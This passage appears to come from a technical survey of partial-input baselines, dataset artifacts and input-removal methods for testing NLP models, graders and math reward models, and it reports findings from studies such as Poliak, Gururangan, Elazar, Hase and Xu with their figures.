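The gains were largest in datasets where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, and 52 of "Nobody", all in contradictions. Single words explained little in FN+, where the cue seems to have been grammar. Its makers produced many of the non-entailed sentences by swapping in a word that did not fit, and the network apparently learned to label clumsy sentences as not entailed.

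Researchers still use this design. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only baseline on top of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

### From the dataset to the model

A high score on partial input is evidence about the dataset, but it does not show how a model trained on whole inputs behaves. Suppose each example has two parts, a premise $x_1$ and a second part $x_2$. The baseline model $g$ is trained on $x_2$ alone, and its accuracy depends on $g(x_2)$. Whether the ordinary model $f$ ignores the premise depends on how $f(x_1, x_2)$ behaves when $x_1$ changes. The two models have different weights, learned from different inputs.

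Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong full-input models of the time. On SNLI, these models scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The drop is consistent with that, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by construction, so a model that followed only the same cues would also score about zero. The full-input models got most of them right, which suggests they used other information too.

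Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on full inputs relies on the hypothesis alone. They trained two versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. The version trained only on hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, and the full-input version reached 91%. They then collected examples that either the hypothesis-only version or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these were most likely to contain a cue. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote its premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise placed the girl in a lush green field (a contradiction), and the edited premise placed her in the Sahara (an entailment). If the full-input version relied on the hypothesis alone, it would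 keep its old answer and be wrong every time.

They edited 50 examples for each change of label. The full-input version then gave the new correct label at these rates:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. On another 300 edited examples from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the model scored about 75%. A word-counting model with access to the full input scored only 16% and 24% on the two sets, so the edits had not simply added a new giveaway word. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline shows that a full-input model might be neglecting the context, but doesn't prove that it is. They compare the model to a person who learns a task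 from flawed examples. Without the context, the person has to use the flaws, but with the full input, the person may still learn the task properly.

Accuracy was only 42% for hypotheses that changed from neutral to entailed, which contradicts their summary that it was consistently above 70%. Perhaps the cues for neutrality, such as length and added detail, are especially hard for a premise to override. The low figure is unlikely to be noise, since there were 50 such examples, although some of the edits may just have been difficult.

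The title's "they don't" is also too general. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the manual edits with a swap test, which let them cover ten datasets. They paired each hypothesis with the premise from another example, chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so they looked at cases where the model had first predicted a different label and measured the percentage in which its prediction changed, which they call the model's attentiveness.

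Attentiveness depended mostly on the training data. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, changed at least 97% of their predictions when the premise was swapped for an unrelated one. Models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82%, so they often kept predicting "contradiction" after the swap. On reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, a larger margin than on MultiNLI, yet the full-input models changed more than 95% of their predictions after a swap. How well a partial-input baseline does therefore doesn't predict how much a full-input model depends on the cue.

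Accuracy didn't predict attentiveness either. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labeled neutral to the MultiNLI training data, the attentiveness of one model, T5-large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. They prompted GPT-3 instead of training it, and its attentiveness on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three examples of each label, although its accuracy improved. Anyone who adds worked examples to a judge's prompt and monitors only its agreement with human labels could miss a similar drop in attentiveness.

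A random swap is a crude edit, though, because unrelated sentences rarely share many words. A model that only counted shared words would change its predictions and appear to use the whole input. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had to leave out SNLI, because its captions are so alike that a random premise gave the expected neutral label in only 70% of the pairs they checked.

### Why failure proves little

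When a baseline fails, it is tempting to conclude that the dataset requires a model to understand the whole input. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a dataset for training graders contains prompts and responses, and each is in either formal or casual English. Let $a = 1$ if the prompt is casual and $b = 1$ if the response is casual. By some accident of collection, the label $y$ is 1, for a bad response, exactly when the two styles differ. This makes $y$ the exclusive-or of the two bits:

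| Prompt casual ($a$) | Response casual ($b$) | Bad response ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common and nothing else in the text predicts the label, then

$$P(y = 1 \mid a = 0) = P(b = 1 \mid a = 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(y = 1 \mid a = 1) = P(b = 0 \mid a = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same holds for $b$ by symmetry. A model that receives only the prompt or only the response can't beat 50%, however powerful it is. A model that receives both can score 100% by memorizing the four rows, without checking whether any answer is right.

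Testing that trained grader might not expose its flaw. Replacing a formal prompt with a casual one flips its verdict, so it appears to use the prompt, and in a sense it does. A legitimate task can produce the same pattern of scores. A balanced dataset can pair each arithmetic problem equally often with its correct answer and with a wrong one, with each answer right as often as it is wrong. Neither the problem nor the answer alone then predicts the label, so a grader can succeed only by checking the answer against the problem. Because both partial-input baselines score 50% on this dataset and on the worthless one, those scores can't distinguish the two.

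The prompt-only and response-only models both score exactly 50% only when prompt styles and response styles are each evenly split. If 60% of responses are casual whatever the style of the prompt, a prompt-only model can score 60% by treating every response as casual. The response-only model still scores 50% as long as the prompts are evenly split. A modest score on partial input can therefore be the only sign of a pattern that solves the whole dataset.

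Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built versions of this for SNLI. In the simplest, they made three copies of every hypothesis, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model is limited to chance because identical inputs have conflicting labels, while a full-input model can read off the answer. A premise-only baseline would catch this, so they also hid the label in pairs of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis:

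| Premise word | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. In a dataset of only these nine pairs, knowing one word leaves all three labels equally likely, while knowing both determines the label. The dataset is therefore a three-label version of exclusive-or.

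Nobody builds a real dataset this way, but real datasets contain patterns that span both parts. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. A model can use that pattern only if it is given both sentences.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber looked for such patterns by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. The BERT-based model's accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. They report that this solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers would therefore have called hard. This is a net figure, the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% that had been wrong. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly switched to contradiction, and the most similar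 training examples showed children smiling at cameras.

They call this an artifact because the noun appears useless to people. That seems a little strong, since people tend to smile at cameras and a person who had to guess might use that fact. The experiment still shows that a partial-input baseline can label an example hard even though a trivial addition makes it solvable.

A failure on partial input also depends on which model was tested. On MultiNLI, fastText reached 53.9% from the hypothesis alone, while the best model that Elazar and colleagues trained reached 61.7%. The answer options in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were chosen so that an ensemble of partial-input and other simple classifiers would fail. This made the questions hard for those classifiers, but BERT then solved the dataset easily with the full input, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber point out.

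### When success is innocent

In the examples so far, baselines succeeded because the dataset contained an accidental cue. Poliak and colleagues found a different case in SPR, where the hypothesis-only network beat the best published full-input result, 86.6% to 80.6%. Many SPR hypotheses are claims that something was aware of an event or sentient during it. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without the premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues considered this uninteresting as a test of inference, but not strictly wrong.

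Large language models encode far more knowledge than that network did, and they can also infer what is missing. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) studied this by deleting the question from multiple-choice items and prompting four open models, including LLaMA-2 70B and Mixtral, to pick the right answer from the four options. They put 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt rather than training the models on the shortened items. The tests were ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where accuracy reached 58.5%.

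They considered three explanations. The first was memorization. To test for it, they removed all the information that distinguished the options, for example by printing the correct answer four times and asking for its original letter. Only a model that had seen the test item could do well, but the models stayed near the majority baseline.

The second explanation was that an individual option can reveal whether it is correct. To test this, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were apparently comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options. HellaSwag's correct endings come from people and its wrong endings from a language model, so these two models may have used an ordinary shortcut, telling the endings apart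 by style.

The third explanation was that the models infer the question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that would fit the four options and then to answer it. The models did about as well this way as when they saw only the options, and in 11 of 12 cases they did better than when they answered a random question from the same test. The researchers then read a sample of LLaMA-2's questions for ARC. Among 50 cases in which the method had led to the correct answer, 43 of the invented questions were answerable from the options, and 18 of those 43 had the same meaning as the original. None was a word-for-word copy, which counts against memorization. Among 50 cases that led to a wrong answer, no invented question matched the original.

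This shows that a model can reconstruct a missing question, but it is weaker evidence that models do so unprompted. Agreement between the two-step method and the plain options-only prompt on which items were answered correctly was only moderate (average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When models invented an answerable question that didn't match the original, they chose the right answer 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Balepur and colleagues therefore say that inferring the question can't explain all of the success, and that shortcuts may account for the rest.

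### Reasoning models without the question

Models that write out their reasoning before answering offer a more direct look at how they guess. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, with and without the question. All of the models scored well above chance from the options alone. The highest figure they highlight is 55.7%, for GPT-5 on ARC. Accuracies for some of the others, from the options alone, were as follows:

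| Model | ARC, direct answer (%) | ARC, with reasoning (%) | MMLU, direct answer (%) | MMLU, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when models saw only the answer options, and in 25 or 27 (the paper gives both numbers) when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning added little to the options-only scores.

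Before using the written reasoning as evidence, the researchers ran three checks on whether it reflected how the models chose. The models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, far more often than expected by chance. GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked, with over 90% accuracy. The researchers also altered 42 ARC items, for instance by duplicating the correct option or replacing an option with "banana", and in every case the models either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

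These checks rule out reasoning unrelated to the answer, but not reasoning that a model composes to justify an answer it would have given anyway, which would easily pass the first two checks. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence".

They then read 180 traces from three models on ARC and sorted what they found into five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which rabbits eat mice
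- noticing patterns across the options
- inferring the question
- using a shallow cue, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number

One model, shown only the answer choices oil, coal, trees and aluminum, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When a trace contained an inferred question and the answer was right, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, it matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

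Whether a cue is shallow or a legitimate pattern is partly a matter of judgment. One ARC item asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and a model without the question chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer chose correctly. This result is better evidence that the model relied on the kitchen cue than the trace alone, because changing the suspected cue changed the outcome.

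*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) turns the distinction into a rule for auditing datasets. It flags a multiple-choice item as having a shortcut if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs in meaning from the original. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which counts as a shortcut, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling, which does not. When GPT-5 judged whether the two questions matched, it agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 validation items. The rule can still misjudge an item, because a model that guesses the wrong question may still have used real knowledge to reject three plainly false options.

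The same innocent explanation can apply to graders. A worked solution usually repeats much of its problem, so a reward model that scores it without the prompt may have recovered enough of the problem to judge it. This explanation doesn't work for every input, though, since a response consisting of "12" doesn't reveal what the question was.

### What each outcome licenses

The table separates models trained or prompted on only one part of the input from models that normally receive all of it. In the last two rows, the tester edits or swaps the rest of the input so that the correct label changes. Deleting the rest would also require the tester to choose what to put in its place.

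| Outcome | The dataset | The model that receives the full input | A single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model trained on one part does well | That part predicts the labels, through an accidental cue or through real knowledge | It could succeed while neglecting the rest; whether it does is open | No conclusion about why the full-input model gave its answer |
| A new model trained on one part stays at chance | This model found no usable pattern in this part; patterns across parts remain possible | It may still use a shortcut that needs both parts | No conclusion; a "hard" example may have a trivial solution |
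| A general model, prompted with one part, does well | Many items are answerable without the rest, by cue, memory or inference | The same model may work differently when it has everything | A shortcut is likelier if the missing part it infers doesn't match the original |
| The full-input model keeps its old answer after the edit | No conclusion | It gives that part too little weight, at least on inputs like these | The answer did not respond to a change that should have reversed it |
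| The full-input model switches to the new correct answer | No conclusion; a cue may be present and unused | It uses that part, though perhaps only through a cue such as shared words | The edited part affected this answer |

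## How the removed part is replaced

When a tester removes part of an input, the model still receives something in its place, even if that is only an empty string or two words that are now adjacent. The choice of replacement can change the result. It also leads to the main objection to reduced-input tests, that they may show only how a model behaves on broken inputs.

### The removal rules

| Removal rule | What takes the place of the removed part | What the model has to do |
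|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; the remaining text closes up | Treat a shorter, often ungrammatical text as an ordinary input |
| Truncation | Nothing; the text stops at the cut | Judge an unfinished text |
| Mask token | A special token for each removed one | Treat that token as "unknown" |
| Neutral text | Filler such as blank spaces or a stock phrase | Give the filler no weight |
| Sampled text | Words drawn from other examples or from a language model | Score many complete but sometimes incoherent texts |
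| Swap | The same part of another example | Judge a pair that doesn't belong together |

How unusual a reduced input is depends on the model as well as the replacement rule. BERT was pretrained to fill in mask tokens, but models pretrained only to predict the next token were not trained on them. A process reward model scores a solution after every step, so it normally receives solutions that stop at the end of a step, but not ones that stop mid-sentence.

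Testers who can change the model's internals can also set a token's embedding to zero or edit the attention mask so that no other token can attend to the removed one. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) masks attention because deletion shifts the positions of the remaining tokens and requires retokenizing the text. Neither option is available when the tester can reach the judge only through an API.

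Researchers have not settled on one way to replace the removed part. To check which tokens matter to a model, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding tokens, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces tokens, and warns that results are comparable only when the replacement is the same.

### Averaging over possible fillings

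With sampled text, the removed part has many possible fillings, so the tester averages the model's scores over them. Let $S$ be the part the tester keeps, $x_S$ its content, and $X_{\bar S}$ a random filling for the rest. The filling can come from the data regardless of what the tester kept:

$$v_{\text{independent}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim p(X_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Or it can come from the cases in which the kept part was the same:

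$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim p(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classified 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, among other choices. They found that some methods draw replacements conditional on the kept part, while others draw them independently of it. They argue that only conditional drawing is consistent with the axioms of probability. If $f$ gives the true probability of a label for every full input, averaging $f$ over conditional draws gives exactly the probability of the label given the kept part. Averaging over independent draws can include combinations of kept and replaced parts that never occur.

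The toy safety classifier, which wrongly flags "how do I kill a Python process", shows how much the choice matters. With everything else deleted, "kill" scores 0.92. If a sampler puts "Python" and "process" back, the score falls to 0.50, below the threshold of 0.6. Suppose that on a programming site these two words always occur together, in 10% of all prompts but in 80% of prompts that contain "kill". Ignoring "how", the average score is 0.88 if the sampler draws the other words independently of "kill" and 0.58 if it draws them conditional on "kill". "Kill" is therefore sufficient only under independent drawing.

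A grader's scores also mean different things under the two formulas. Independent drawing pairs a worked solution with unrelated problems, which amounts to repeating a swap test many times, so a good grader should give low scores. Conditional drawing pairs the solution with problems it might answer. A good grader could then give high scores, so a high average would not be evidence of a shortcut.

### The out-of-distribution objection

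Most reduced inputs are "out of distribution", meaning they are unlike anything in the model's training data. If a prediction changes when part of the input is removed, that part may have mattered, or the gap may have disrupted the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this disruption can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

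In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes that such networks make. As they blacked out more square patches of ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. The blank area may also have influenced the predictions in Carter and colleagues' study, so the border pixels they found sufficient may not have been sufficient on their own.

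These disruptions mostly destroyed correct predictions, whereas a shortcut test measures which predictions survive. If a grader still ranks solutions in the same order without the problem, random disruption is a poor explanation, because it would have scrambled the order. Bias toward one class is a more serious problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that drifts toward "healthy" when irrelevant regions are masked, even with the tumour still visible. Its "healthy" verdicts would tend to survive almost any removal. If a safety classifier drifted toward "harmless" on damaged text, its surviving "harmless" verdicts could likewise be mistaken for shortcut reliance, so testers should report survival separately for each label.

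Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different version of the objection, which concerns what determines a model's output after features are replaced. They argue that for one trained model, the replacement is unambiguously why its confidence fell, but the new output may depend on little that the model learned. They imagine a BERT model trained to label the sentiment of single words. A tester masks the word and compares the model's original prediction with its output for the mask token alone. Since no training example contained that token, the output depends largely on the model's starting point, the random seed and the training settings, while people who read the result expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

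Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019), in *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, applied input reduction to BERT sentiment classifiers and acknowledged that the method needs meaningful confidence values on unseen inputs. They judged the values good enough because most of the remnants they discussed could be interpreted sensibly. This shows that the remnants were plausible, but not that they faithfully reflected how the model made its predictions.

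### Choosing a less disruptive rule

One response is to remove the part in a way that disrupts the model less. Jain and colleagues did this with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. When they dropped patches instead of blacking them out, its prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

Deleting words disturbs language models, even though the words themselves are easy to remove, as Jain and colleagues also remark. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short movie-review excerpts. They removed random tokens in five ways and used accuracy to measure how far each method took the input out of distribution. Mask tokens and attention masks did best. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2,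 and up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens for BERT.

Sampled text, in which a language model chose the replacement words, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, although it should have looked the most natural. Accuracy may be misleading here because a plausible filler word, unlike a mask, adds content. It can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, and the classifier would then be right to change its label.

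### Retraining on reduced inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the mismatch by retraining. Their procedure, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), tests whether an explanation method has found the important pixels:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture by their estimated importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
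4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

One test of retraining used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the useless features were removed first, so the worst possible ranking of the features by importance looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

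Retraining means the experiment no longer tests the original model, as Hooker and colleagues concede. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the dataset's key features more than measuring a particular model. For graders, retraining on reduced inputs amounts to a partial-input baseline, which doesn't show how the grader already in use behaves.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, which would be hard to repeat with a large reward model.

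### Training the model to handle missing parts

Developers can train the model they intend to use on both full and reduced inputs, instead of training a separate model for the test. Hase and colleagues propose a version called Counterfactual Training, which pairs every training example with a copy that has the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered average accuracy on full inputs by 0.7 points across six datasets. It also raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal rules.

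This training also changed which small sets of words seemed sufficient. For each SNLI example, Hase and colleagues tried many random subsets and kept the one that best preserved the model's confidence. Ordinary models were on average 1.5 points more confident on the chosen subsets than on the full inputs, while models trained on reduced inputs were 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on masked text, which makes it easier to find a subset that produces extreme confidence. If they are right, some sufficient input subsets are products of the search and are weak evidence of the model's usual reasons. But the two groups of models have different weights, so the extra training may also have changed which words they relied on.

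The general drawback of training with masks is that it changes the model under test. A developer can deploy the new version and test that one, but an outside auditor who has to judge an existing model cannot.

Training on shortened copies can also teach a grader the shortcut the tester is looking for, because the copies keep their labels and the model learns to guess the label from what remains. This is reasonable for many reviews, where a few words can reveal the sentiment. But a mathematics grader trained on copies without the problem would learn to predict correctness from the solution alone. In datasets that pair a question with a document, Hase and colleagues never removed the question, because the question determines how the model should process the document.

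Entropy training, the remedy that Feng and colleagues used against very short remnants, teaches the opposite lesson, which is to be uncertain about reduced inputs. It cost almost no accuracy on full ones:

| Task | Model accuracy before (%) | Model accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Human accuracy also rose with the new remnants, from 31.7% to 51.6% on SQuAD and from 40.6% to 51.9% on VQA. On SNLI, it rose by 3 to 5 points for entailment and contradiction but fell by 2 points for neutral pairs. For the question about Tesla's spending, the model's confidence on the final remnant dropped from 0.91 to 0.52.

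Feng and colleagues also looked at simpler remedies. Stopping ordinary training earlier didn't help, since versions of the SQuAD network saved at every stage of training produced similar fragments. They argue that rescaling a model's confidence to match its overall accuracy wouldn't help either, because this adjusts all predictions together and doesn't single out those made on fragments.

Entropy training suits graders better than Counterfactual Training because it doesn't reward guessing from the part that remains. A reward model has no list of answers to spread probability over, but developers could train it to score two solutions equally when the problem is missing, so that the predicted preference is close to one half. This wouldn't prove that the grader uses the problem properly when it is present, because the grader might only have learned to recognise an empty prompt.

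### Correcting the model's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the vector of raw class scores $z$ that the model gives to a reduced input and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

The correction's matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are fitted so that the corrected prediction on a reduced input matches the model's prediction on the full one. A separate correction is recommended for each proportion of missing features. The measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class on full and on reduced inputs. The experiments included Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, with missing words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". Across medical images, text and tables, the correction often did as well as retraining or better.

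MCal takes little compute, but it adjusts the outputs to make the two predictions match, and a reduced-input test is meant to measure whether they match. A linear correction is too simple to restore missing information about a particular example, but it could raise the survival rate by shifting predictions toward the right mix of classes. The method also requires the model's raw class scores, which some API providers withhold.

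### Removal rules for large language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared removal rules on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each input, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation method ranked highest. They either deleted the rest or replaced it with tokens from other examples, after excluding words on a list of those that gave away a label. If $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, the share of the prediction that the kept tokens preserve is

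$$\frac{s(\text{reduced}) - s(\text{blank})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{blank})}.$$

In one example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive sentiment and a blank input at 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 if the other words are deleted, which preserves 79% of the difference between those two scores, but 0.61 if they are replaced with sampled filler, which preserves 39%.

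They then compared the chosen tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is how often the chosen set preserved more of the prediction than a random one. These are three of the results for tokens ranked by the model's attention:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion (%) | Win rate with sampled filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI (short sentence pairs) | 86.4 | 42.6 |
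| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB (long movie reviews) | 71.3 | 91.8 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the explanation appears to have found the important tokens when the removed text is deleted, but appears to have done worse than chance when that text is replaced with sampled filler. Such large gaps were unusual, and the median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. Changing the replacement rule reversed the verdict in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. A tester who uses one model and one rule can't know whether another rule would reverse their verdict.

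Mask tokens worked badly on GPT-2. In a small check on SST-2, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with masking. Hase and colleagues' advice to use mask tokens therefore seems to hold for models like BERT but not for language models that generate text from left to right.

When the filler is sampled, the test result depends on the sampler. In the toy classifier, the average of 0.58 for "kill" came entirely from the assumed word frequencies, so a different sampler would have given a different number. Sampled words can also carry evidence about the label. Basu and Chakraborty found that their list of excluded words had no topic words for a dataset of news topics, so the filler could include them. They estimated that this was rare.

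### Controls for a sound test

None of these replacement rules is neutral, so the test should use at least two that change the input in different ways, such as deletion and sampled filler. Basu and Chakraborty recommend this and treat agreement between rules as strong evidence and the size of any disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Scoring a blank input as well shows whether the verdict was only the model's default.

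The tester also needs to remove random parts of the same length. Basu and Chakraborty compared the usual comprehensiveness score with this random-removal control on reasoning steps from ten large commercial and open models, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The two methods disagreed in 53 cases. In 49 of these, the usual score gave a positive result that the control did not support, because removing almost anything damaged the output. The same control applies when a verdict survives the removal of most of the input. If five random words from a response preserve a grader's verdict as often as the five that a search selected, the selected words probably aren't the cue.

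The amounts of text kept have to match closely when methods are compared. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score. Explanation methods that gave higher scores overall kept more of the text and could look better for that reason alone. To correct for this, they raise all the scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens.

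Finally, people should see the same reduced input as the model, along with a random one of equal length, as in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. If people can still reach the verdict from the input the model saw, the fact that the model keeps its verdict is not evidence of a shortcut. People should also be allowed to answer that the reduced input doesn't contain enough information to decide.

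## Reward models scored without the prompt

Xu and colleagues tested four mathematics reward models, which kept their scores when the problem was removed. Two were process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two had 8 billion parameters and were built on Llama 3.1, one scoring whole solutions and the other scoring steps. The researchers took problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math, and used Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models to write the solutions. For process reward models, they used the score of the last step as the score of the solution.

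### Deleting, swapping and altering the problem

Xu and colleagues first measured how much each alteration changed the smaller Skywork model's scores, using 32 solutions per problem. Deleting the problem generally changed the scores least. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed them more, and keeping only the problem and the final answer changed them more still. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones, without changing the rest of the wording, changed the scores more than deleting or swapping the whole problem, especially on GSM8K.

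The same reward model ranked sets of 4 to 32 candidate solutions on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Deleting the problem changed the ranking least, and deleting the first half of the steps changed it much more.

The last experiment used best-of-N selection and measured how often the top-scored solution was correct. These are average accuracies, in percent, over four of the datasets:

| Reward model and number of candidates | No reward model | Full input | Problem deleted | First half of steps deleted | Last half of steps deleted | Problem swapped |
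|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, whole solutions, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, steps, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

For Skywork 7B, the last two figures are the means of the four datasets' results, although the paper prints 64.5 and 64.7.

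Xu and colleagues emphasise that the smaller Skywork model lost only 0.4 points when the problem was missing. But the reward model had added only 2.1 points to begin with, because the Qwen model that wrote the solutions was already right most of the time. Differences this small are also hard to separate from chance. Deleting the problem raised accuracy on MATH500 from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

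The Llama reward models are a better test because they had more room to improve results. The one scoring whole solutions added 10.4 points with the full input and 7.4 without the problem, so the problem accounted for more than a quarter of its benefit. When either Llama model was given the wrong problem, results were slightly worse than with no reward model. A grader that did not use the problem would have performed equally well in all three conditions.

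### Why deletion changes so little

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and complete, and do not check whether it follows from the problem. Two other explanations could account for much of the evidence.

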